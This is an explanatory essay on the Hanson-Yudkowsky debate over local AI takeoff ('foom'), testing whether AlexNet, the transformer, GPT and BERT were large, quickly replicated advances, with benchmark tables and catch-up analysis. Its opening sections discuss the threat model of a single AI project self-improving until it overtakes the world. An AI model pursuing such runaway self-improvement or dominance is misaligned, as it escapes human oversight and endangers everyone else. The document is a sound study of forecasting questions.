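# Whether the major deep-learning breakthroughs were lumpy or quickly replicated

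## The dispute over lumpy progress, and how to measure a lead

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. It has dominated the field since 2012, and five advances stand out. AlexNet, a program that names the objects in photographs, won an international competition by a wide margin in 2012. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language systems, in 2017. The San Francisco company OpenAI released GPT-3, a very large text-generating system, in 2020, and ChatGPT, a chat assistant trained with the help of human ratings, in 2022. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a system that works through a long chain of steps before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable system, R1, in January 2025.

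These events are relevant to an older dispute over whether a single AI project could rapidly outgrow all others, until it was more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Some writers on AI risk think this could happen, and call it a local takeoff, or "foom". Sceptics answer that technology seldom develops that way, and that AI will follow the usual pattern, in which many teams learn from one another and none gets far ahead. Much of the disagreement is about whether progress in AI is lumpy, meaning that a few large advances account for most of the value. The answer matters in practice because, if one system will dominate, a great deal depends on its aims, whereas a world of many systems with similar abilities needs rules that bind all their owners.

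### Models, weights and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple transformation and passes the result on. Nearly all of the network's parameters (the numbers that training can change) are weights, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably.

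Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with more examples, often for weeks on thousands of chips. Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations the training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers choose the architecture, which is the pattern of layers and connections, before training starts. The network's abilities otherwise come almost entirely from the data and the compute.

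A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. A program can use it to write by repeatedly picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and running the network again. Anyone who has the model's weights can run it. Open-weight models are those whose developers let anyone download the weights. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access.

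Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as photographs to label or examination questions to answer. Without benchmarks, nobody could say precisely that one team had equalled another. But once the best models score near the maximum, the test can no longer show which is better, and a developer can tune a model to a well-known test without making it much better at anything else. The frontier consists of the most capable models released by a given date.

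### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, has been the most persistent critic of local takeoff. In late 2008 he debated it on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists largely of their posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving tools. The company keeps its improvements to itself, uses each round of better tools to make the next, and plans to reveal itself once it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

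Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This small team had a head start in a powerful, self-reinforcing technology, but it did not overtake the world. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and that these insights accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a key idea.

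The first premise of Hanson's general argument is that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, he cited the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The curve has jumps, but the biggest of them make up a small part of the total gain. Some ideas are large, and he names nuclear weapons as one, but a large idea usually needs many smaller ones around it before it works, which evens out the pace of progress.

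Hanson accepts that a small team working in secret can find one improvement that transforms a single product. But an AI able to do most of the mental work in an economy would be closer in scope to a nation than to a product. National economies combine the work of a great many firms and grow much more steadily than any one firm does. In his view, an AI with that range would need thousands of good components, and no single discovery could supply them all.

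It follows that one team could jump far ahead only by finding an exceptionally large innovation and keeping it to itself. Hanson states both conditions in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*: there must be a powerful set of undiscovered ideas about AI architecture, and one team must be able to find it first and hide it for long enough. Hanson compared the scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic. Two of his fifteen reasons for doubting it were that architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research, and that better hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms.

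Hanson had already put a rough number on the difficulty near the end of the 2008 debate. He imagined a project finding twenty deep insights in succession, each of which doubled the system's effectiveness and so helped the project reach the next. Together these would make the system about a million times more effective, but Hanson thought even this was far too little for one project to overtake the world. Anyone who believes in local takeoff therefore has to assume more insights or stronger ones. From his years in AI research, he remembered endless variation on a few recycled designs. By 2023 he put the chance of the full scenario, in which the AI also becomes an agent with changed goals, at much less than one per cent. He reasoned that very lumpy advances, advances that improve abilities across the board, and powerful techniques that stay secret within one project for long are each rare,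 so all three together must be rarer still.

Whether one AI project could pull far ahead is a separate question from how fast AI will make the economy grow and when human-level AI will arrive. Hanson expects AI to speed up economic growth enormously once it can replace most workers, but his argument is about where that growth happens and leaves open how fast it will be. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even if no AI gets far ahead of the others, all of them together might leave humans behind. Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast looks much weaker now, but the case against a single runaway project doesn't depend on it.

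### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate rested mainly on self-improvement. Natural selection designed animals and humans designed machines, but neither design process changed much from one round to the next. The human brain that invented science, for example, is much the same as the one that invented farming. An AI that could rewrite its own design would remove this limit, since each improvement would make it better at finding further ones. He also thought the step from chimpanzee to human showed how much a change in brain design could matter. Hanson replied that the difference in brains was modest, and that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on what they had learned.

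In October 2017 Yudkowsky offered new evidence in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Google's AI company DeepMind had built a series of programs that play the board game Go. Earlier versions used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and they first learned from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games. It started from the rules, played against itself, and learned from the outcomes to choose better moves. After three days it was stronger than any human player, and it became the strongest version DeepMind had produced.

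Yudkowsky pointed out that with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind had thrown away all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and obtained a better player. He took Hanson's thesis to be that such stores of accumulated detail were the main obstacle to rapid gains, but here they had not been an obstacle. He was also impressed that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any self-improvement in his sense of the word. And a single laboratory had done it, although on the distributed picture a laboratory should depend on components from a market of suppliers. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed world with perfect rules, in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo Zero was nothing like a general intelligence. He still thought the result counted in his favour, and admitted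 that he would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson made two replies. One was that computer science already had a number of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was another. He said engineers still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and one more simple tool is little evidence about whether simple tools will ever be enough.

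His other reply was that a single big gain in AI should hardly change the estimated distribution of gains, just as one very large earthquake should hardly change estimates of how earthquakes vary in size, because those estimates already allow for a rare large one. Two in a row would count for more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a field with ordinary progress has a 60 per cent chance of producing at least one result as startling as AlphaGo Zero in ten years, and an unusually lumpy field has a 90 per cent chance. Seeing one such result should then raise the odds that the field is unusually lumpy by a factor of only 1.5. If the chances of two such results in quick succession are 10 and 40 per cent, seeing both should raise the odds by a factor of four. The adjustment after one result is small partly because Yudkowsky picked AlphaGo Zero out of a decade of research for being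 startling, and most fields produce something startling in a decade.

The earthquake comparison supports Hanson less than it seems to, though, because a handful of very large earthquakes release a large share of a century's seismic energy. A distribution can be stable and still be lumpy. His reply gives a reason not to revise an estimate after one surprising event, but it doesn't show that the estimate was right to begin with.

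Hanson described evidence that would change his mind. He proposed checking whether citations and patent values are more unequal in machine learning than in other fields. In the interview with AI Impacts he added a more direct test, whether a better architecture makes a system 10 or 100 times as good, rather than 10 per cent better or twice as good. If it does, a team that found one could suddenly be far ahead. He admitted in the same interview that AlphaGo was a lump, although in line with the lumps of the previous seventy years, and recalled an analysis in which the program's strength was on trend after allowing for the computing power behind it. This is awkward for his position, because if more computing power brings progress, a project that can outspend all the others on it might jump ahead.

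### How large, and for how long

Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either that Google had special chips that others could not get, or that DeepMind had private expertise in using published ideas. He was explaining why an originator, the team that first shows an advance, might have it alone for a while. That question has little to do with the size of the advance, but the word "lumpy" tends to conflate the two.

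Hanson had separated lumpiness from leaks in 2008. His list, printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky, gives conditions that make the best competitor in an industry much better than the rest. One is "lumpy design", because quality varies more when it depends on a few crucial choices. "Info leaks" is a separate entry and has the opposite effect, because the more competitors can learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best. Hanson used leaks to explain why farming and industry, though huge changes, gave no single group the total victory that one form of life won over its early rivals. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own.

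Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | Others match it soon | The originator has it alone for long |
|---|---|---|
| **Large advance** | The frontier jumps, and several teams soon stand at the new level | One team is far ahead of everyone; a local takeoff needs a case of this kind |
| **Small advance** | Ordinary distributed innovation | A modest trade secret, important only if one firm collects many of them |

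The top left cell is the easiest to overlook in this debate. A result can astonish the whole field and still be widely replicated a year later. One side can cite its size as proof of lumpiness and the other its spread as proof that no team stays ahead, and both would be describing the result correctly. Hanson's conclusion requires only that advances be small or that others soon have them.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the top right cell. Many improvements in physics and engineering had produced no nuclear explosion before July 1945, when the United States tested a device with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. The example also shows that a jump in results need not come from a single big idea, since the last of many small improvements can carry a design over a threshold.

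Whether a lead is long enough for a local takeoff depends on how fast the originator can turn the advance into further advances. Four years was long enough to matter in 1945, and it would be a very long time in present-day AI. Hanson describes a local takeoff as running its course in days to months. If an AI system could improve itself at that speed, a six-month lead would be ample, and a record of rivals always catching up within a year would offer little reassurance. If each further step still takes large teams and a new round of training, a six-month lead is worth roughly one step. A history of past leads can show how long they lasted, but it gives little indication of how much a future system could do in the same time.

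### Catch-up time

Catch-up time is the time from the originator's first public result to an equal result by someone else. The term is ambiguous unless we specify who that someone is, because three different events can count as catching up.

A lead can be measured to any of three dates. The first is when a rival equals the result by any method. This is the natural measure for competition between companies, but it can mislead about copying, because a rival that matches a new model after three months had very likely started its own before the first one appeared. The second is when someone completes a deliberate copy of that particular system. This date shows more about how hard the system is to rebuild, provided that someone with enough money wanted to rebuild it. When no copy exists, lack of interest is sometimes the whole explanation. The third is when an open-weight model of equal ability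 appears. From then on, anyone with suitable hardware can run the capability and alter it, and neither the originator nor its rivals can control who uses it. These dates can be years apart for the same advance, so saying that the field "caught up in ten months" means little without specifying which date is meant.

The choice of starting date causes as much trouble. If a developer finishes training a model in January, announces its results in June and releases it to customers in August, and a rival publishes an equal score in December, the lead could be counted as eleven, six or four months. Counting from the end of training comes closest to measuring how long the developer alone had the capability, which matters most for a takeoff inside one company, but outsiders rarely know that date. The release date depends on commercial plans and safety testing as well as research. The first public result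 is a better starting point for comparisons because it is usually on record and is also when competitors learn that the capability is possible. However, the rival may have had its own model since September. Comparing public dates therefore gives a fair picture only if both companies hold back their results for about the same time, so that the two delays cancel.

Short catch-up times also do not mean that the leader loses its place. A follower that reproduces every result after six months may stay six months behind indefinitely, because the originator keeps advancing. Even when a follower matches its scores, the originator may keep its customers, the data they generate, its engineers and its stock of chips, and these can matter more to its position than the technique did.

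### Routes by which an advance spreads

If the originator of a breakthrough keeps its work secret, that blocks some ways of catching up but not others. It is therefore useful to know how followers caught up as well as when.

Publication is the simplest way for others to catch up. For much of the history of deep learning, researchers published their methods openly, often with code. When they also released the weights, others could catch up in the time it took to download them. With only a paper, others had to rebuild the system and pay for the training compute, which cost little for many methods and a great deal for some of the biggest models.

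When the originator publishes only part of the recipe, other teams are left with deliberate replication, which means aiming for the known result and working out the missing parts by experiment. Their great advantage is knowing that the approach works, because the originator had to spend money before anyone could be sure of that. They also know roughly what score to expect, so they can tell when they have made a mistake.

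A rival often does not need the exact method to match a result. Small changes to known methods can produce the same score, especially when most laboratories start from the same published designs and use the same software. Hanson's 2008 list includes shared standards because competitors who build in similar ways can make better use of whatever leaks out. AlphaGo Zero itself used a type of network that other researchers had already described.

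In independent discovery, two teams reach the same idea without either learning it from the other. Secrecy cannot prevent this. Independent discovery is hard to prove because the two teams have usually read the same papers and faced the same obvious next problem. The best evidence is a dated record showing that the second team was working on the idea before the first announced anything.

An engineer who has trained a very large model knows things that papers leave out, such as which settings fail and what early signs of trouble look like, and can take this knowledge to a new employer without any documents. The closed store of expertise that Yudkowsky discussed in remarks published by MIRI is a real advantage for as long as the experts stay.

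Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can pick up much of the originator's result without learning how the originator achieved it. The follower needs only access to the outputs, not a paper or a former employee, and a company that sells a model to the public has to provide that access. The method works best for staying close behind, because a model that only imitates another has no obvious way to overtake it. If the leader stopped, the follower would have to find the next advance by some other means.

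## AlexNet and image recognition, 2012–2014

AlexNet's lead over its rivals is unusually easy to measure because the network first appeared in an annual competition with fixed rules, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. From 2010, the organisers gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on. The teams' programs then sorted new photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "red fox", "water bottle" and "restaurant", and the organisers scored the answers against hidden labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules and lists the teams' results for the first five years.

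The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the labelled category was not among a program's guesses. A program could name up to five categories for each photograph. The organisers allowed five because each photograph had only one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program that named the apple first would not really have made a mistake.

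In the first two contests, engineers designed most of each program by hand. They wrote code that described every small patch of a photograph, typically by the directions in which its brightness changed (a method called SIFT). Another step, such as computing a Fisher vector, condensed these descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole picture. Only the last step, a fairly simple learning program called a support vector machine, used the labels to find the boundary between one category and the rest. A team from Xerox won in 2011 with a system of this kind.

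Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). It quotes the deep-learning pioneers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who recalled that most vision researchers had "largely forsaken" the type of network that won in 2012.

### How AlexNet worked

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, describes a system that learned every step of image recognition from the raw pixels. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were graduate students at the University of Toronto, and Hinton was their professor. They entered the 2012 ImageNet contest as team SuperVision, and their network is now called AlexNet, after Krizhevsky.

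AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers, the first five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer applies small grids of weights (filters) at every position across the image, so a filter that responds to a slanted edge can detect one anywhere. The first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels, and later layers combined their responses into more complex patterns. Convolutional layers need few weights because each filter reuses the same ones at every position. Each convolutional layer held no more than about one per cent of the parameters, but removing any one of them made the results worse. In the last three layers, every unit took input from every unit in the layer before, and the final layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

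Much of AlexNet's design was meant to make such a large network trainable. Units in older networks usually passed their total input through a curve that flattens at both ends, where changing a weight barely affects the output and learning slows. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which compute f(x) = max(0, x), so a positive total passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. In a trial on a smaller network, the rectified units reached a given error rate in one-sixth as many training steps.

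A network of this size can also memorise its training photographs instead of learning features that carry over to new ones. The Toronto team used two main methods to reduce this. One was data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by altering existing ones. The team cut random patches out of each photograph, flipped some of them left to right and shifted the colours slightly. The other was dropout, which switched off each unit in two of the last three layers with a probability of one half for each training example. This kept units from depending on particular other units, so each had to be useful in many combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network memorised too much.

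Training AlexNet took five to six days on two GTX 580s, which are video-game graphics cards. The network was too big for one card's three gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that memory and training time limited the network's size, and that they expected better results simply from waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets.

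### The size of the jump

Using only the contest's training data, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 16.4 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up from the University of Tokyo. The Toronto paper gives 15.3 per cent, but that entry was also trained on extra ImageNet photographs, so the like-for-like gap is just under ten points. That gap is far too large to be chance. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test photographs and found 99.9 per cent confidence intervals of 16.0 to 16.8 per cent for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7 per cent for Tokyo. The table gives each year's two best results from their lists, excluding entries that used extra data.

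| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs and two universities | 28.2% | Xerox | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | Amsterdam and Trento | 31.0% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | Tokyo | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Singapore | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | Oxford (VGG) | 7.3% |

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by nearly twice the winning margin of either of the two previous years. In 2013, the winner beat the second-place team by little more than one percentage point.

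AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) converts the jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 between 2011 and 2012. That is almost four years of progress in one year, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. However, equal drops in error aren't equally hard, since going from 50 per cent to 49 is easier than going from 2 to 1. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which gave four years, and with its reciprocal, which gave six. All three results fall short of the ten-year threshold the group was testing for.

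These estimates are fragile because only two contests preceded AlexNet's, so the trend rests on the difference between two results. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The organisers also replaced some categories in 2011 and 2012, although Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable. Another reasonable baseline, the progress of older methods through 2012, gives a larger jump. The best 2012 team without a deep network did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods had gained only about two points in two years. At that rate, AlexNet's margin over the runner-up equalled nearly ten years of progress.

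The later contests also suggest that 2012 was more the start of a faster trend than an isolated jump. AlexNet cut the winning error by 36 per cent, the 2013 winner cut it by another 29 per cent, and the 2014 winner by another 43 per cent. In 2015 a network called ResNet reached 3.57 per cent, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). That nearly halved the error again and took it below the roughly 5 per cent that a trained person achieves. Two of the three improvements after 2012 were proportionally larger than AlexNet's.

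Whether this progress counts as lumpy depends on how much of it is credited to AlexNet. The winning error had fallen to 2.25 per cent by 2017, when the organisers ended the classification contest. AlexNet's own improvement accounts for a little over a third of the fall since 2010, measured in percentage points. The share rises to about nine-tenths if all the later convolutional networks are counted as consequences of the same idea.

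AlexNet's error rate was lower than the 2011 winner's by a factor of 1.6, far short of the tenfold gain in Hanson's test, which the field took until 2017 to reach. This favours Hanson, but error rates are a poor guide to usefulness, because a modest fall can make an unreliable program usable. AlexNet was the first entry to pass the human beginner level set in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

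### Earlier work

Most of AlexNet's parts already existed. LeCun had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, trained deep convolutional networks on graphics cards. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare their two-card layout to Cireşan's design. AlexNet's rectified linear units came from an earlier paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. Dropout was newer, but it also came from a separate paper by Hinton's group.

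Deep networks were also doing well in speech recognition. In 2012 researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported in a joint paper that deep networks had beaten the standard statistical models on several benchmarks, sometimes by a large margin. Hinton's group at Toronto was one of the four, so these were not fully independent discoveries. But the three companies already had some experience with deep networks when they read about AlexNet.

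Krizhevsky and colleagues measured only small gains from individual parts of the design. Training the network on two graphics cards lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with training one with half as many filters on a single card. Damping units whose neighbours are very active also lowered it by 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarises neighbouring responses lowered it by 0.3. These results fit Hanson's claim that a large idea needs many smaller ones before it works. The combination still may not have been obvious, since most of the ingredients had been public for at least a year and only one of the six teams in the 2012 classification contest put them together at this scale. Cireşan's group had both the networks and the graphics cards, so somebody else might well have done it within a year or two, but it's impossible to tell from the contest results.

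### The 2013 and 2014 contests

The Toronto team published its method and released its code for training convolutional networks on graphics cards. The encyclopedia article *AlexNet* lists the code under the New BSD licence, which lets anyone reuse and change the software, even in commercial products.

The 2013 ImageNet contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Of the 18 teams in the classification task, nine beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 per cent. Rivals therefore took about a year at most to catch up. Because the contest was annual, its results can't show whether some of them were ready sooner.

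Some of the nine had built directly on AlexNet. Adobe and the National University of Singapore cited the Toronto paper as a key reference for their entries, which had error rates of 15.2 and 13.0 per cent. Two established vision groups roughly halved their error rates in a year, Amsterdam from 29.6 to 14.3 per cent and Oxford from 27.0 to 15.2. But access to the published method did not guarantee a similar result. A team from St Petersburg that cited the same paper reached only 20.9 per cent, and the Tokyo group that had come second in 2012 improved only to 24.4.

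Catching up did not take a large organisation either. Matthew Zeiler is the only person listed on the winning entry, from his company Clarifai. He chose his architectures by visualising what the layers of a trained network respond to, and averaged the predictions of several large networks. Andrew Howard, a consultant who also entered alone, came fourth with an error rate of 13.6 per cent. One person could compete because a network like AlexNet could be trained in about a week on a couple of graphics cards. AlexNet is therefore a favourable case for the view that advances spread quickly, and the same reasoning would not apply to a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

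At the end of 2013 New York University's OverFeat team, whose entry had an error of 14.2 per cent, released a trained network that others could download instead of training their own. The three dates for catching up (rivals, deliberate copies and open weights) therefore all fell within little more than a year of AlexNet.

In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks, and teams had moved on to building deeper ones. Google's GoogLeNet used layers that compress the information passing through them, so the network could be much deeper and wider with little extra computation. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford tested plainer networks with up to 19 layers of weights, compared with eight in AlexNet. The error rate of their VGG entry was less than one percentage point higher than Google's.

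### What the originators kept

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever founded the company DNNresearch in 2012. They sold it to Google in March 2013 (University of Toronto, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, 2013). The parties did not disclose the terms at the time (The Next Web, *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch*, 2013). Metz later reported in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Hinton had auctioned the technology for $44 million.

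Google paid almost $15 million each for three people who knew how to make such networks work. It did not get exclusive use of the method, because the paper and code were already public. The three also gained access to far more computing power. Hinton told AFP (*Google buys machine learning startup*, 2013) that he wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation". Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* that the company had offered Hinton the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. This was a considerable attraction, because the memory of two graphics cards had limited their earlier experiment.

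The purchase strengthened Google's research staff, but competitors could still match its image recognition. None of the three was on the team that won the 2014 contest for Google. Two members of that team, Yangqing Jia and Pierre Sermanet, had entered the 2013 contest for Berkeley and New York University. Google's competitors could hire experts too. In December 2013, Facebook announced that LeCun would head its research centre, as the machine-learning blog Marginally Interesting (2014) noted. He had been on the OverFeat team, which had already beaten AlexNet's score.

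## The transformer, 2017–2019

AlexNet ran well on graphics cards because a convolutional layer can process every part of a photograph at the same time. The best language networks of the period used the cards less efficiently because they processed a sentence one word at a time. In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a design without this restriction. It was a larger advance than AlexNet by some measures, and Google made it freely available right away.

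### Recurrent networks and the first use of attention

Older language networks were recurrent. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the sentence in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word, it computes a new state from the old state and the new word: h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}). The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has extra components for preserving information over many words.

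This design has two weaknesses. First, the network cannot compute the state for the tenth word until it has the state for the ninth, so a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once is left mostly idle. Engineers can train on several sentences in parallel, but memory limits how many, especially when the sentences are long. Second, information from an early word must survive every later update.

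The second weakness was severe in translation. The neural translation systems of 2014 used one recurrent network, the encoder, to turn the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another, the decoder, to produce the translation from that list. A fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed keeping the encoder's state for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the system scores how relevant each source word is at that point and averages the states, weighted by those scores. The paper called this mechanism attention.

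They trained both kinds of system on the same English and French texts and compared them by BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human translation. For systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. The older design's translations got much worse as sentences grew longer, but those of the system with attention did not. With longer training, the system with attention reached 28.5, still below the 33.3 of Moses, a conventional phrase-based program. It scored slightly higher than Moses on sentences that contained only words in its vocabulary.

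Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to a recurrent network, so their system still read the words of a sentence in order. Over the next three years, several groups looked for alternatives to recurrence. Some built translation systems from convolutional layers. In 2016, Jakob Uszkoreit of Google helped design a small network that compared pairs of sentences using attention without recurrence, and he then proposed replacing recurrence with attention entirely.

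### How the transformer works

In a transformer, attention connects the words of a sentence to one another. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every word by combining information from all the words. To do this, it multiplies each word's current list by three sets of learned weights, which gives the word a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a word's query with every key to decide how relevant each word is, then mixes the values in those proportions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the whole operation as

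softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

where Q, K and V are tables that hold one query, key or value per row. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. To get a dot product, multiply the first numbers of the two lists, then the second numbers, and so on, and add up the results. The symbol d_k is the length of each key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

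For example, we can compute the new list for "slept" in the sentence "the cat slept". The numbers here are invented, whereas a real network learns the weights that produce them. The query for "slept" is (2, 0, 1, 0), so each key also has four numbers and √d_k is 2.

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (2, 0) |
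| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 10) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (4, 2) |

The dot product for "cat" is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. The three exponentials add to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The result for "slept" is 0.090 × (2, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (4, 2), or about (1.16, 7.14). Two-thirds of the weight falls on "cat", so the new list for "slept" contains information about who slept.

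Without the division by √d_k, "cat" would have taken 87 per cent of the weight. The effect is stronger with longer keys, because their dot products tend to be larger, and the original transformer used keys of 64 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, softmax would give almost all the weight to one word and learning would slow, as it had with the flattening curves in networks before AlexNet.

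The calculation for "slept" doesn't need the finished results for "the" or "cat", so a graphics card can compute all three rows together as a few large matrix multiplications. A recurrent layer needs as many consecutive steps as there are words, while an attention layer needs the same small number however long the sentence is. An attention layer also connects any two words directly. But each word needs a score for every other word, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. For sentences of ordinary length, an attention layer still took less computation than a recurrent layer.

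Each layer of the full network runs eight sets of attention in parallel, so that different sets can pick up different relations between words. A weighted average ignores word order, so the network adds a signal for each word's position to its input. In the decoder, a mask gives zero weight to all later words, because otherwise the network could copy the right answer during training instead of learning to predict it.

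### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. The table compares it with the best earlier systems they list. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, which improves the score but multiplies the computation required.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute for German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
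| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Google's mixture-of-experts system | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, small version | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large transformer took three and a half days to train on eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors, and the small one took twelve hours. In English-to-German translation, the large model scored two BLEU points above the best ensemble. The English-to-French result is less certain, because "Attention Is All You Need" gives the score as 41.8 in its abstract and results table but 41.0 in its text. The lower figure would put the transformer behind the convolutional ensemble.

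The improvement in quality was larger than the ones just before it, but not startling. The saving in compute was more unusual. In translation into German, the small transformer beat the best earlier ensemble with about one twenty-third of the compute.

As with AlexNet, many of the transformer's parts came from elsewhere. Attention came from Bahdanau's group in Montreal, and the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it from ResNet, the image network of 2015. Vaswani and colleagues tried removing or changing individual parts. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points, and training without dropout lowered it by 1.2. Replacing their formula for word positions with learned values made almost no difference.

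### GPT and BERT

Google released the code with the paper, so anyone with eight suitable graphics processors could try to repeat the translation results within days. Other laboratories then used the design for purposes other than translation.

In June 2018 OpenAI presented the first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues built a twelve-layer model from the decoder half of the transformer and trained it to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, training it briefly on labelled examples of each task. The model beat the best earlier results on nine of twelve tasks, although many of its competitors were designed for a single task. It scored 72.8 on GLUE, a benchmark that combines several tests of language understanding, against a previous best of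 68.9. One of the paper's four authors, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to build AlexNet and had since moved from Google to OpenAI. None of the four had co-written the transformer paper.

Google overtook OpenAI in four months. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a transformer, to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of a gap, while GPT could use only the text before it. They made one version the same size as GPT for comparison, and it did better on every task they reported, averaging 79.6 against 75.1. Part of this gain may have come from additional training text, since Google's team used Wikipedia as well as books. A version three times larger scored 80.5 on the official GLUE ranking.

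Devlin and colleagues released both their code and their trained weights. A user starting from those weights could reproduce all the paper's results in a few hours on one graphics processor. By then the transformer was so familiar that the team referred readers to guides instead of describing it in full.

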